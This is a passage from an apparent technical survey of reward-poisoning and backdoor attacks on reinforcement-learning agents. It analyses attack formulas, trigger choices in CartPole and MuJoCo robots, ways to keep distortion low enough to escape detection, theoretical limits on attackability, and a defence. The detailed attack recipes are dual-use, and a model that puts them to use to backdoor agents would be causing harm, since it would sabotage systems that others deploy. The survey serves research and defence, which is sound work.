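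The single loop comes from *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2020). It takes larger steps on the lower level than on the upper, so that the lower-level solution tracks changes in the upper-level variables. For a strongly convex upper objective, the squared distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to $K^{-2/3}$ after $K$ steps, so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps. Without convexity, the method approaches only a nearly stationary point, and the rate is $K^{-2/5}$, so a tenfold reduction takes about 316 times as many steps.

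Hong and colleagues know of no general test for whether an upper objective is convex. If the attacker uses tables and does not change transitions, the upper objective here is strongly convex for the reason given earlier, so the faster rate could apply. Strong convexity fails once the attacker also changes transitions, because $\delta$ multiplies the Q-values. The slower rate therefore applies to the maze test.

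Even the faster rate can guarantee very little when the agent plans far ahead, with $\gamma$ close to 1. Raising all the Q-values by 1 changes each reward by only $1-\gamma$ and leaves the margins unchanged. The curvature in that direction is $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.0001 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The error bound of Hong and colleagues grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the curvature, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 could make the bound 10,000 times larger.

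The theory also has conditions that the two attacks meet only in part.

| Condition | Li and colleagues, maze | Zhang and colleagues, robots and CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex lower level | Yes | Not in general, because of the networks |
| Unbiased samples of the upper gradient | Nearly, but the same next state serves both levels | No, because the agent visits states unevenly |
| Upper steps shrink relative to lower steps | Not reported | No, the ratio of learning rates is fixed at 1 to 10 |
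| Objective stays the same throughout | No, the penalty coefficient grows | Yes, the coefficient stays at 20 |

Hong and colleagues also require the upper objective's gradient with respect to the lower variable to be bounded. Here that gradient is $\Delta$, which has no upper limit, but keeping the Q-values within a fixed range would probably be enough. Each update would then mix the old reward change with a bounded new value, so the reward change could not grow indefinitely. A proof therefore seems feasible for the simplest case, a tabular attack that alters only rewards, with a fixed coefficient, evenly sampled data and fresh samples for the upper level. It would not apply to the neural networks that make the attack practical.

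*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, by Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), might seem closer because it concerns reinforcement learning directly. But its lower level is an agent looking for its best policy, as in the formulation of Ma and colleagues. The agent's return is not a convex function of its policy, so the gradient formula of Ghadimi and Wang does not apply. Shen and colleagues instead penalise the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return under the current rewards:

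$$\min_{x,\,\pi}\; f(x,\pi) + \lambda\Big(\max_{\pi'}V_x^{\pi'} - V_x^{\pi}\Big)$$

Here $x$ sets the rewards and $V_x^\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under them. They prove that the coefficient $\lambda$ must grow in proportion to $1/\delta$ to reduce the gap to $\delta$, and that their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the penalised problem. Every step requires a nearly optimal policy for the current rewards, so an attacker would have to train an agent almost to completion each time it adjusted the rewards. Li and colleagues avoid this repeated training because they know the target policy in advance and can write its optimality as a set of inequalities.

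*A Single-Loop Bilevel Deep Learning Method for Optimal Control of Obstacle Problems* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions for a problem from physics and engineering. It analyses neural networks trained on both levels at once and requires only that the lower-level objective be weakly convex, meaning that it becomes convex after adding a large enough quadratic term. Any function whose gradient changes at a limited rate is weakly convex, so a smooth version of Zhang and colleagues' lower level might qualify if its parameters stayed within a bounded range. But the method also replaces the lower level with a smoothed condition that the attack does not use, so the result does not carry over directly.

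Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study agents that must also respect a constraint, such as a safety limit. Several policies may then be equally good, and a small change in the rewards can change the best policy abruptly. They therefore judge the upper level, on average, by the policy that a specified training algorithm returns rather than by the best policy. To measure how rewards affect that policy, they replace each reward with one of two extreme values, chosen at random so that the average equals the original reward. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and $-2$ with probability 0.375. The original rewards then influence training only through these probabilities, which are easy to differentiate.

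Their guarantee is again for a stationary point, and the number of samples grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many. The method would also be poorly suited to a stealthy attacker. Every reward the agent received would lie outside the true range, so a simple range check would flag it unless the attacker did the calculation in a private copy of the training process. Saxena and Aggarwal also assume a simulator that can return to an earlier state and continue from it independently. An attacker with such a simulator could already avoid the double-sampling problem by drawing two next states for the same action.

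## What the tests on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2D show

The attack has no convergence proof when neural networks replace the tables, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CartPole and on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2D, using six margins from 0.01 to 4, and repeated each test five times.

### The tasks and their triggers

Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the standard version of CartPole, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, so the return is the number of steps the run lasts. A run ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Hopper and Walker2D, the agent earns rewards for staying upright and moving forward, for up to 1,000 steps.

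All three triggers are states that the rules allow. The Farama Foundation's Hopper and Walker2D pages give limits for the angle of the torso, which Zhang and colleagues presumably call the head.

| Task | Trigger | Range in which the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart more than 0.5 to the right | Up to 2.4 either side of the centre |
| Hopper | Angle between 3 and 4 degrees | About 11.5 degrees either way |
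| Walker2D | Leaning back more than 34 degrees | About 57 degrees either way |

To activate the backdoor, Zhang and colleagues start the cart in the trigger position, or set the robot's angle to a trigger value at a chosen step. Unlike a sticker in front of a camera, this changes the true state. The agent's next movements can then take it out of the trigger range.

The triggers alone do little harm to a normally trained agent, which lost 1.5% of its return in CartPole, 1.1% in Hopper and 5.4% in Walker2D. The attack therefore comes close to meeting Kiourti and colleagues' condition that a normal agent should perform well despite the trigger.

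### Returns at six margins

The table gives each backdoored agent's return with and without the trigger. The percentages are changes from the normal agent's return under the same conditions.

| Margin | CartPole, triggered | CartPole, clean | Hopper, triggered | Hopper, clean | Walker2D, triggered | Walker2D, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal agent | 464 | 471 | 3449 | 3486 | 3350 | 3541 |
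| 0.01 | 442 (−4.74%) | 463 (−1.70%) | 963 (−72.08%) | 2696 (−22.64%) | 1213 (−63.78%) | 3221 (−9.02%) |
| 0.1 | 400 (−13.79%) | 458 (−2.76%) | 1091 (−68.35%) | 2669 (−23.42%) | 1307 (−60.97%) | 3407 (−3.78%) |
| 0.25 | 362 (−21.98%) | 462 (−1.91%) | 517 (−85.01%) | 3251 (−6.72%) | 962 (−71.27%) | 3378 (−4.59%) |
| 0.5 | 345 (−25.65%) | 460 (−2.33%) | 610 (−82.31%) | 3410 (−2.18%) | 507 (−84.87%) | 2635 (−25.57%) |
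| 2 | 304 (−34.48%) | 465 (−1.27%) | 497 (−85.57%) | 3272 (−6.14%) | 544 (−83.76%) | 2813 (−20.56%) |
| 4 | 136 (−70.69%) | 468 (−0.63%) | 741 (−78.50%) | 2811 (−19.36%) | 363 (−89.16%) | 2694 (−23.91%) |

On both robots, the trigger reduced the agent's return by at least 60% at every margin. The normal Hopper agent earned about 3.5 per step, so it would collect a return of 610 in about 175 steps.

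The abstract reports that the attack cut Hopper's return by 82.31% with the trigger and 2.18% without it, and Walker2D's by 71.27% and 4.59%. These results use different margins, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. At a margin of 0.5, Walker2D lost 25.57% of its clean return. A margin of 0.25 works fairly well for both robots but lowers CartPole's triggered return by only 22%. CartPole needs a margin of 4 for a large effect, and at that margin both robots lose about a fifth or more of their clean return. An attacker with only one chance to tamper with a victim's training cannot try six margins and keep the best.

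The paper's text also understates Walker2D's largest clean loss. It gives 23.91%, the loss at a margin of 4, but the loss at a margin of 0.5 was larger.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off, in which a larger margin makes the backdoor more effective but requires more changes to the rewards, which can make training unstable. Walker2D roughly fits this account. CartPole fits only the part about effectiveness, because its clean loss was smallest at the largest margin. Hopper's clean loss was 22.64% at the smallest margin and fell to 2.18% at a margin of 0.5 before rising again.

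A small margin might also harm normal behaviour, because spreading the distortion can reduce the normal action's lead in untriggered states. With a margin of 0.01, that lead can shrink almost to a tie, and a small error in the agent's Q-values could then change its action. A moderate margin would avoid both problems. This explanation is only a conjecture, and the differences may partly be chance, since Zhang and colleagues report averages without any measure of variability.

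*Beware Untrusted Simulators* gives an idea of how large that spread could be. Rathbun and colleagues trained unpoisoned Hopper agents from five random seeds and reported an average return of 2,085 with a standard deviation of 287, or 14% of the average. Their backdoored agents averaged 2,322, which is 11% higher, probably by chance. If the agents of Zhang and colleagues varied as much between training runs, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 9%. A clean loss of 2.18% would then be indistinguishable from zero or from 6.72%. The triggered losses are far too large to be due to chance, and chance would also be unlikely to explain Hopper's clean losses of more than 22%.

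### Reward distortion compared with three simpler attacks

In a separate experiment on CartPole, Zhang and colleagues compared the size of their attack's reward changes with that of three simpler attacks. In triggered states, the min-max attack gives the target action the highest reward and every other action the lowest, much like the fixed rewards of Kiourti and colleagues. The random attack adds a random bonus of limited size to the target action and a random penalty to the others. The neighbourhood attack subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for any action other than the target.

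Distortion here is the sum of squared reward changes over states sampled uniformly from either the whole state space or only its triggered part.

| Attack | Triggered return | Clean return | Distortion, all states | Distortion, triggered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 9 | 497 | 1.75 | 4.004 |
| Min-max | 7 | 496 | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Random | 16 | 490 | 3.97 | 9.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 497 | 1.58 | 1.64 |

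All four attacks work about equally well, but they differ in distortion. The new attack's distortion is about 10% lower than the next best attack's over all states and 59% lower in triggered states.

The returns differ from those in the first experiment. Here the trigger makes the pole fall after 8 steps, close to the fastest it can fall, whereas the backdoored agent in the first experiment lasted 136 steps even at a margin of 4. The normal agent also did better here, reaching the maximum of 500 instead of 471. Different training settings may explain both gaps, but the gaps make it unsafe to pair the low distortion in this experiment with the returns in the first.

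The neighbourhood attack comes from Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied attackers who want to teach a target policy without a trigger, and designed this attack as a plausible baseline for continuous actions. In their tests it proved less efficient than their main attack. It subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the agent's action is farther than some radius from the target action. If the radius is large, the agent may settle on an action that is not very close to the target. If it is small, the agent may rarely land inside it and find out that the penalty disappears. Xu and Singh's main attack avoids this choice by making the penalty grow with distance:

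$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - c\, d\big(a, \pi^\dagger(s)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the largest penalty and $d$ is the distance between the two actions, scaled between 0 and 1. When actions are discrete, $d$ is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. CartPole has only two actions, so the "neighbourhood" attack there amounts to Xu and Singh's main attack confined to triggered states, which makes it a stronger baseline than its name suggests.

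The attacker chooses the size of the penalty, however. Subtracting 2 from the reward for one of the two actions gives a distortion of about 4, since the changes are squared. If a penalty of 1 were enough to install the backdoor, the distortion would fall to 1, below that of the new attack. A fair comparison would give each baseline the smallest penalty that still works.

The new attack's advantage in overall distortion, measured over all states, is also uncertain. The trigger zone runs from 0.5 to 2.4 on a track 4.8 long, so it covers 39.6% of the track. An attack that changes rewards only in that zone should have an overall distortion of about 39.6% of its triggered distortion. The min-max and random attacks fit this almost exactly. For the neighbourhood attack, the same calculation gives 1.59, but Zhang and colleagues report 1.75. If 1.59 is correct, the new attack's overall distortion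 of 1.58 is only 0.01 lower.

The same calculation shows where the new attack puts its changes. If $x$ is its average distortion outside the trigger zone, then

$$0.396 \times 1.64 + 0.604\,x = 1.58$$

and $x$ is about 1.54. The attack changes rewards almost as much in normal states as in triggered ones. Zhang and colleagues present this spreading as an advantage, because the simpler attacks concentrate larger changes on the triggered states.

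Which attack has the lower average distortion depends on how often the agent visits each state. The cart starts within 0.05 of the centre, and a competent agent should keep it from drifting far. Suppose 5% of the training records come from the trigger zone, with both actions equally common. The table adds together the changes for both actions, but each record covers only one, so the average distortion per record is about 0.77 for the new attack and 0.13 for min-max. The new attack has the lower average only if triggered states make up more than about 31% of the records, which would be unexpected because the trigger was chosen for its rarity.

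The fixed penalty would compare even better if we counted the records the attacker actually alters. Xu and Singh measure the total change the attacker makes during training, and their attack changes nothing when the agent takes the target action. If an agent takes that action on 98% of its visits to triggered states, the attacker alters only the records of the other 2%.

CartPole is also a poor test of stealth because every true reward is 1. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks*, Rathbun and colleagues require altered rewards to stay within the range of the true ones, which would rule out any change in CartPole. Anyone who knew that every reward should be 1 could detect the three simpler attacks in the trigger zone and the new attack almost anywhere on the track.

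### Why rare states make awkward triggers

An attacker who changes only rewards can't teach the agent anything about a triggered state until the agent reaches one. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues avoid this wait by inserting the trigger into a chosen share of the training records. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs the agent to visit triggered states often enough in training to learn the bad action, but rarely enough in normal use to keep the backdoor hidden.

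A rough calculation shows how these two needs conflict. Suppose a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, reward builds up evenly, and entering a triggered state ends the run.

| How often the agent enters a triggered state | Visits in a million training steps | Clean return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 37% |
| Once in 10,000 steps | 100 | 5% |
| Once in 100,000 steps | 10 | 0.5% |

For a clean loss below 5%, the attacker would have only about 100 visits. Hopper has 512 possible actions, so an agent choosing at random would have less than a one in five chance of trying any particular action during those visits. It helps that a neural network can learn from similar states and actions, but the attacker still has little data.

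The attack probably works because agents visit the trigger states often early in training, while they are still failing, and rarely once they improve. A Hopper run starts within about 0.3 degrees of upright and ends once the torso tilts past 11.5 degrees, so an agent that is still learning and falls in the trigger's direction must pass through 3 to 4 degrees. A cart that runs off the right end of the CartPole track must likewise pass position 0.5. Much of the training on the bad action would therefore have to happen early, and the agent would have to retain that action through the rest of its training.

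A skilled agent may still occasionally encounter the trigger by accident. This could explain part of the loss of performance in clean runs of Hopper, but the published returns do not separate this effect from a general decline in the agent's skill. Counting how often the trigger occurred in those runs would distinguish the two.

### Missing comparisons

Zhang and colleagues did not test their attack against any detector or compare it with SleeperNets, which had appeared the year before. SleeperNets was designed for discrete actions, but they could have used it on their robots because they had already made the robots' actions discrete. They ran the three simpler attacks only in CartPole, the easiest of the tasks. Rathbun and colleagues tested several attacks in seven environments and found that results from one may not carry over to another. SpecDRL and the simulator attack from *Beware Untrusted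 Simulators* came out in 2026, too late for Zhang and colleagues to include.

The reported results also omit how often the agent takes the target action in triggered states. This rate can't be inferred from a fall in return, because an attack can lower the return without teaching the agent the intended behaviour. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL to Hopper, the agent took the target action in only 25.6% of triggered states, yet its clean return fell from 2,085 to 985.

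The harmful behaviour was also easy to teach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failures such as dropping the pole are mostly unstructured, and that redirecting the agent to a different task would be a better demonstration. A robot can fall over after a few bad actions, but walking to a destination the attacker chose takes a long series of good ones. The small average distortion in CartPole is not evidence of how much distortion such a goal would require.

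The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. It seems to have only one version, dated 27 November 2025, and no one appears to have replicated it independently by October 2026. The nearest later work is *CS-GBA* (2026), which attacks Hopper, Walker2D and a third robot, HalfCheetah. It neither confirms nor contradicts these results, because it poisons a fixed data set instead of an agent's ongoing training and uses the BAFFLE attack of Gong and colleagues as its baseline.

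## When limited reward changes cannot install a policy

The proof by Ma and colleagues that an attacker can teach any policy assumes that the attacker can change the reward for each state and action separately and by any amount. In practice, a training program may clip rewards to a fixed range. An agent may also represent states by a few shared features, so that changing the reward in one state also changes the agent's value estimates for others. Either restriction can make some policies impossible to teach.

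### Rewards that must stay between 0 and 1

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, A and B. At each step, the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Each episode lasts two steps, with no discounting.

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
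| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to stay in whichever state it is in, A or B. It must keep all rewards between 0 and 1, and it may not change the rewards for staying. Starting from A, an agent that stays twice earns 0.5, while one that switches to B and then stays earns the reward for switching plus 0.6. The attacker can cut the reward for switching only to 0, so even under the best attack, staying in A earns 0.1 less than switching. An agent that learns properly will therefore not adopt the attacker's policy.

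The attacker does not change the rewards for staying, which keeps the total change small, as in the attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues. Rangi and colleagues add up all the reward changes over $T$ training episodes and look for attacks whose total grows more slowly than $T$, which rules out changing a reward that the agent collects in almost every episode. In the example, raising the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to 0.31 would succeed, because staying twice would then earn 0.62. This would add 0.12 to the total change per episode, or 1,200 over 10,000 episodes that start in A. Some attackers might accept a total that large, so the example rules out only attacks whose total grows more slowly than $T$.

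Without the limits on rewards, the attacker can always lower the rewards for other actions far enough. Rakhsha and colleagues proved this for tasks that never end, again leaving the target actions' rewards unchanged. Rangi and colleagues give a version for an attacker who does not know the transition probabilities. At step $h$ of an episode with $H$ steps, any action other than the target receives the reward

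$$\hat r = \mu(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - \epsilon - (H-h)(\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min})$$

Here $\mu(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$ is the target action's average reward, and $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average rewards over all states and actions. The last term cancels the largest advantage the other action could gain over the remaining steps. The attacker estimates all three averages and allows for error. In state A at the first step, with a margin of 0.1, the reward for switching becomes $0.25 - 0.1 - 0.75 = -0.6$. Switching to B and staying there is then worth 0, so the agent stays in A.

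An attacker who can also override the agent's actions can succeed while keeping rewards between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent picks an action other than the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. An agent that tries to switch from A then stays there and earns $0 + 0.25$, less than the 0.5 it would earn by choosing to stay twice. This works in any environment where every target action has a positive average reward. Overriding actions without changing rewards is not enough, because an agent that tries to switch would also earn 0.5 and have no reason to prefer staying. Q-Incept avoids the same limit by editing the recorded actions.

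### A limit on the size of each change

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) limit the size of each reward change to $\Delta$ instead of the range of the altered rewards. They study a Q-learning agent and an attacker who knows the environment and can read the agent's Q-values.

Suppose the target policy names one action in each state, and let $G$ be the largest amount by which a target action is behind the best action. By the same reasoning as in Ma and colleagues' cost bounds, and however the attacker times the changes, the attack fails if

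$$\Delta < \tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,G$$

and an attack exists if

$$\Delta > \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,G$$

The theorems do not cover the range between these thresholds, which can be wide. In the two-state example of Ma and colleagues, where staying is worth 10 and moving 9, $G$ is 1 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. Changing every reward by slightly more than 0.5, well inside this range, is enough to make the agent move.

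Zhang and colleagues suggest that a designer can make an environment harder to attack by giving the best actions a large lead over the others. Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise both thresholds tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same.

Even a feasible attack may take too long. If the reward changes depend only on the current state and action, the agent has to find the target states by itself, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed an attack that uses the agent's Q-values to steer it to one target state at a time, starting with the farthest. For a small number of target states, the time this attack takes grows only polynomially with the size of the environment.

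This would help with the rare triggered states of a backdoor. But the steering requires larger reward changes, and part of the time bound grows exponentially with the number of target states. With two actions and 10% random exploration, that factor is 20 for one target state and 8,000 for three.

### When states share features

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, $d$ numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, where $\theta_h$ is the list of weights at step $h$ of an episode. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features, so the Q-values are too. The attacker can change only the weights, and each weight affects every state-action pair that has the corresponding feature.

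For example, suppose that a robot's preference for stopping over driving is $w_0 + w_1x$, where $x$ is a sensor reading. The attacker can make the robot stop at high readings or at low ones, but cannot make it stop at 1 and drive at 0 and 2, because the preference at 1 is the average of the preferences at 0 and 2. The attacker could easily teach this policy if the robot learned a separate preference for each reading.

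The test finds the largest lead that an attacker can give the target policy:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\;\epsilon$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h, \qquad \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt d$$

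The first two constraints apply at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. The inequality is the usual margin condition, except that the margin is now the quantity to maximise. The equality ensures that the attacker changes no rewards when the agent takes the target actions. The last constraint limits the size of the altered weights. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve when the states and actions are finite.

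The paper calls an environment attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. A no-regret learner is one whose regret, the total reward it loses during training by not following the best policy, grows more slowly than $T$. The main theorem is that the environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^* > 0$.

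The paper's program gives a gap of $-0.1$ for the example of Rangi and colleagues, the same shortfall as in the direct calculation. Each of the four state-action pairs has its own feature, so the linear model is equivalent to a table. The gap is $-0.1$ only under two extra conditions. First, the altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The program's limit on the weights would allow a reward of $-1$ for switching in both states, which would make switching from A worth $-0.4$ and the gap positive. Second, some episodes must start in B. If they all started in A, the target policy would never visit B, and the program would let the attacker lower the reward for staying in B.

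The paper also claims that the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues follow from its program, with a gap of

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{2}{1+\gamma}\Big(\Delta - \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,G\Big)$$

The attack from 2020 guarantees this lead, but a larger one may be possible. In the two-state example of Ma and colleagues, changing all four rewards by 0.6 gives moving a lead of 0.2, whereas the formula gives $-0.37$.

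### Why the sign of the gap matters

If the gap is positive, the attacker changes the reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. Under the altered rewards, each departure adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to the agent's regret, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by $\epsilon^*$. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the regret is 2,000 after a million episodes. The agent has then departed at most 20,000 times, or in 2% of episodes. If regret grows with the square root of $T$, there are at most 200,000 departures after 100 million episodes, or 0.2%. Each reward change has a limited size, so the total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than training time.

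When the gap is negative, the proof needs only one no-regret learner that no attack with limited reward changes can control. It uses LSVI-UCB, which fits the weights by least squares and adds a bonus for actions with uncertain value estimates. If an attack with limited reward changes succeeded, LSVI-UCB would take the target actions so often that the attacker's few changes to their rewards would average out, and its estimates for these actions would approach their true values. It would still rank these actions at least as high as the alternatives, so its estimates would yield weights that satisfy the program with a gap of zero or more, which contradicts the negative gap.

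If the gap is zero, the attacker can at best create a tie. A learner can break the tie either way without regret, so the attacker cannot rely on the learner to choose the target action. The paper's argument for this case applies only to the kind of reward changes modelled in the program.

The result for negative gaps is also narrower than the abstract suggests. The abstract refers to standard algorithms with no special defences, but the proof uses a modified LSVI-UCB in which the regularisation that pulls the weights towards zero grows during training instead of staying constant. A different learner might also be easier to control. For example, one that ignored the features and stored a separate value for each state-action pair could learn policies that no set of shared weights can represent.

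The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the environment. The paper also describes a black-box attack, which first steers the agent towards the target policy and then uses the collected data to design penalties for other actions. The upper bound on its cost grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Over 100 million episodes, $T^{3/4}$ is a million, while $\sqrt T$ is 10,000. The procedure returns "non-attackable" if it cannot certify an attack, but another attack might still work.

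### Tests on learned features

Most benchmark environments are not linear, so the researchers used CTRL to learn features that make them approximately linear. They tested four tasks, each with its own target policy. The attacker wanted Half-Cheetah to run backwards, the car in MountainCar to climb the wrong hill, Pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright, and the agent in FrozenLake, a grid world, to miss its goal.

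For each task, some CTRL runs produced a positive gap and others did not. The researchers collected 100 of each kind and attacked the agent for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction. For the cost columns, the researchers fitted a straight line to the early costs and checked whether later costs fell below it.

| Task | Gap positive: cost levelled off | Gap positive: agent adopted target behaviour | Gap not positive: cost did not level off | Gap not positive: agent did not adopt it |
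|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, but in MountainCar the attack succeeded in 12% of the cases that the test had classed as robust. The paper's conclusion that the program "accurately predicts attack success in the original environments" is therefore too strong. The test also classed the same environment as robust with some of the features CTRL learned and as not robust with others. The gap depends on the features as well as the environment, so it cannot show that Half-Cheetah itself is safe.

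A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers generated linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, then added random errors to the quantities in the program. With the largest errors in the reward weights, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where the gap was clearly positive or negative, but in only 60% where it was within 0.1 of zero. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even small errors in the features often did.

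### What the gap means for a backdoor

The program can apply to backdoors only if the target policy sometimes visits triggered states. It ignores states that the policy never visits, so it does not cover a trigger that is absent from training.

In the earlier example with a normal state N and a triggered state T, "good" gives a reward of 1 in T and "bad" gives 0, and both lead to N. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and the attacker may not alter the reward for "bad", the best it can do is lower the reward for "good" to 0. The two actions then tie, so the gap is zero and the environment counts as robust. An attacker allowed to alter the reward for "bad" can also raise it to 0.5. If T appears once in 1,000 steps, this changes rewards by a total of about 500 over a million steps. The total change grows in proportion to training time but stays small because triggered states are rare. Testing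 only whether it grows more slowly than training time can therefore make a backdoor look harder to install than it is.

Shared features impose a stricter limit, which a calculation that is not from the paper makes clear. Suppose the Q-values are $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, and let $x$ be the features of "good" minus those of "bad" in a normal state. Let $\tilde x$ be the same difference when the trigger is present. The attacker needs "good" to lead by $\epsilon$ without the trigger and "bad" to lead by $\epsilon$ with it:

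$$w^\top x \ge \epsilon, \qquad w^\top \tilde x \le -\epsilon$$

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives $w^\top(x-\tilde x) \ge 2\epsilon$. A weighted sum cannot exceed the size of the weights times the size of the features, so

$$\|w\| \ge \frac{2\epsilon}{\|x-\tilde x\|}$$

With a margin of 0.5 and a trigger that shifts the feature difference by 0.01, the weight vector must have a norm of at least 100. In a linear MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, the norm of the Q-value weights can be at most $2H\sqrt d$, a standard bound that the paper also uses. With ten features ($d = 10$) and ten steps per episode ($H = 10$), the bound is about 63, so the attacker could not install this backdoor with any rewards in that range. A trigger that shifted the difference by 0.1 would need a norm of only 10, which the bound permits.

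If the trigger does not change the features, then $x = \tilde x$ and no weights can satisfy both conditions. A faint trigger that changes the features just enough to make this possible has a drawback for the attacker, because any natural disturbance that shifts the features in the same way will also activate the backdoor.

The Hopper trigger, an angle between 3 and 4 degrees, could not be installed in an agent whose Q-values were linear in the angle if its normal action were the same on both sides of that range. With the other readings unchanged, the bad action's Q-value lead over the normal action at 3.5 degrees would be the average of its leads at 2.5 and 4.5 degrees. Both of those must be negative for the agent to act normally outside the range, so the lead at 3.5 degrees would be negative too. However, the 2025 attack worked with this trigger against an agent that used a neural network.

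### Why deep networks remain an open case

A neural network often computes its Q-values as a weighted sum of the outputs of its last hidden layer. The limit above applies to those outputs once training has finished, but the network learns them from the rewards, including those the attacker altered. Training can therefore make the outputs for two nearly identical observations very different. If three layers each multiplied a difference of 0.01 by 5, it would grow to 1.25, and the smallest possible weights would fall from 100 to 0.8.

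A test of the features before the attack could therefore rule out a backdoor that training under attack would make possible. It could also wrongly class a backdoor as possible, because a network does not always learn a policy it can represent. The only firm conclusion is that an agent without memory cannot respond differently to two identical observations, however many layers it has.

Experiments on deep agents do not establish the missing limit, because when an approximate attack fails, a better one might still install the target policy. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, steered several deep agents towards target policies without prior knowledge of the environment. They limited how many rounds of training the attacker could poison and how much it could change in each. They wrote the attack as a bi-level problem but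 could not solve it exactly, because the best change in one round depends on data the agent has not yet collected. Their method instead estimates which rounds are most vulnerable and attacks those.

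## What the attack models give a defender

An attacker who changes rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern, because they never move a reward further than the margin requires. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, uses this pattern to find a policy that performs reasonably well under the true rewards, even though the defender sees only the altered ones.

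### Reasoning back from the altered rewards

The attacker in this model knows the environment and teaches a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ without a trigger. The score $J_R(\pi)$ of a policy under rewards $R$ is its expected discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. With true rewards $R^0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{R}\; \|R - R^0\|_2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi^\dagger) \ge J_R(\pi^\dagger_{s\to a}) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

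Here $\pi^\dagger_{s\to a}$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the target policy everywhere else. The margin $\epsilon$ is measured in overall score, whereas Zhang and colleagues require a margin in Q-values.

The defender receives the altered rewards $\hat R$ and knows the transition probabilities. The best policy under $\hat R$ is the attacker's target, so the defender can work out $\pi^\dagger$ too. Suppose for now that the defender also knows the margin. Write $\mathcal{A}(R,\pi^\dagger,\epsilon)$ for the rewards the attack would produce if the true rewards were $R$. The defender then solves

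$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{R}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \hat R = \mathcal{A}(R,\pi^\dagger,\epsilon)$$

The inner minimum is taken over every set of true rewards that could have led to what the defender sees, and the defender picks the policy with the best worst case.

A task with one state and two actions shows how this works. "Good" has a true reward of 1, "bad" has a true reward of 0, and the attacker wants "bad" to lead by 0.5. The cheapest attack splits the change evenly, so the defender sees 0.25 for "good" and 0.75 for "bad". The true rewards must then have been $0.25+\alpha$ and $0.75-\alpha$ for some $\alpha \ge 0$. If the defender takes "good" with probability $p$, the true score is

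$$0.75 - 0.5\,p + \alpha\,(2p-1)$$

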